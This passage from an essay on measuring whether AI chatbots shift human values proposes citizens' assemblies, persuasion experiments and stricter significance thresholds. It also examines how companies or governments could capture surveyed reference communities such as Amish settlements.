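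People who understand the statistics should decide whether AI caused a gap, but they have no special authority on whether the change is an improvement, which is a moral question. Neither do AI companies, which have products to defend, or the holdouts, whose own views are part of the dispute. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot is probably the best available judge, even though many of its members would use AI. It could hear from holdouts without letting them decide.

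Experiments could give the assembly some evidence. Researchers might randomly assign people to talk with either a chatbot that argues that daughters owe their fathers care or one that argues they don't. If both were equally persuasive, commercial chatbots probably moved people in one direction more because of how companies built them than because the reasons were stronger. If one persuaded far more people, its reasons might be better. But people may also accept a weak argument because they like its conclusion, and many tired daughters would like to hear that they owe less.

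Researchers could also show people how their answers had changed and what the chatbot had told them, then ask whether they still endorsed the new view. Someone who said yes might only be defending a mistake, but it would be a warning if many people changed back. The people who bear the burdens should also have a say, and here they include the fathers as well as the daughters.

The assembly would also need protection from false alarms. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a yearly survey with 200 questions about values would show about ten gaps by chance, and critics of AI could publicise those ten and ignore the rest. Researchers should therefore use a stricter threshold, and choose both the threshold and the questions before they see any answers.

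### Once the answers are worth money

Companies and governments have little reason to influence a group whose views affect nothing, but they would have more reason if the group's answers could delay a product. Economists use the term "capture" for an industry gaining control of its regulator, an idea George Stigler developed in a 1971 paper.

If a one-year delay would cost a company $1 billion and the community of 5,000 decides by majority vote, the company could offer 2,501 members $10,000 each for about $25 million, or 2.5% of what it stood to lose. Buying a majority in an electorate of 50 million at the same price would cost about $250 billion. Open bribery would probably be illegal, but a new clinic, well-paid jobs or a generous donation to the school might work just as well.

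Television ratings have a similar weakness, because a small sample of households determines how much advertisers pay. Nielsen, the company that measures American audiences, keeps the identities of its households secret. In 1966 it sued a man who had tried to raise the ratings of a Carol Channing special by sending questionnaires about it to households in the sample. Researchers surveying the values of an Amish settlement could keep the respondents' identities secret, but anyone who wanted to influence the results could probably still find the settlement.

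Governments have different ways to apply pressure. Many religious communities depend on legal exemptions, and as the New York vaccination case shows, a legislature can repeal one and officials can then fine a small school tens of thousands of dollars. A community that hoped to keep its other exemptions might hesitate to criticise an AI programme that ministers favoured. A government could also choose a community that approved of its plans as its official reference population, and it would probably find one among the roughly 2,600 Amish churches.

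Capture can also come from inside the group. If a group's opinion could delay a law, the bishops or rabbis who delivered it would gain influence with politicians, and members who disagreed would become more inconvenient to them. Ordinary members might also overstate their views if they knew their answers could help block a product they disliked, and the survey would then measure what they wanted to happen rather than what they valued.

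All these pressures grow with the group's power, so a group with a veto would probably provide worse evidence than one that had only answered a survey. Using many groups and choosing by lot each year which to survey would make the pressure more expensive to apply. If a community's answers appeared in a report alongside those of twenty others, a company would have little to gain by building it a clinic.
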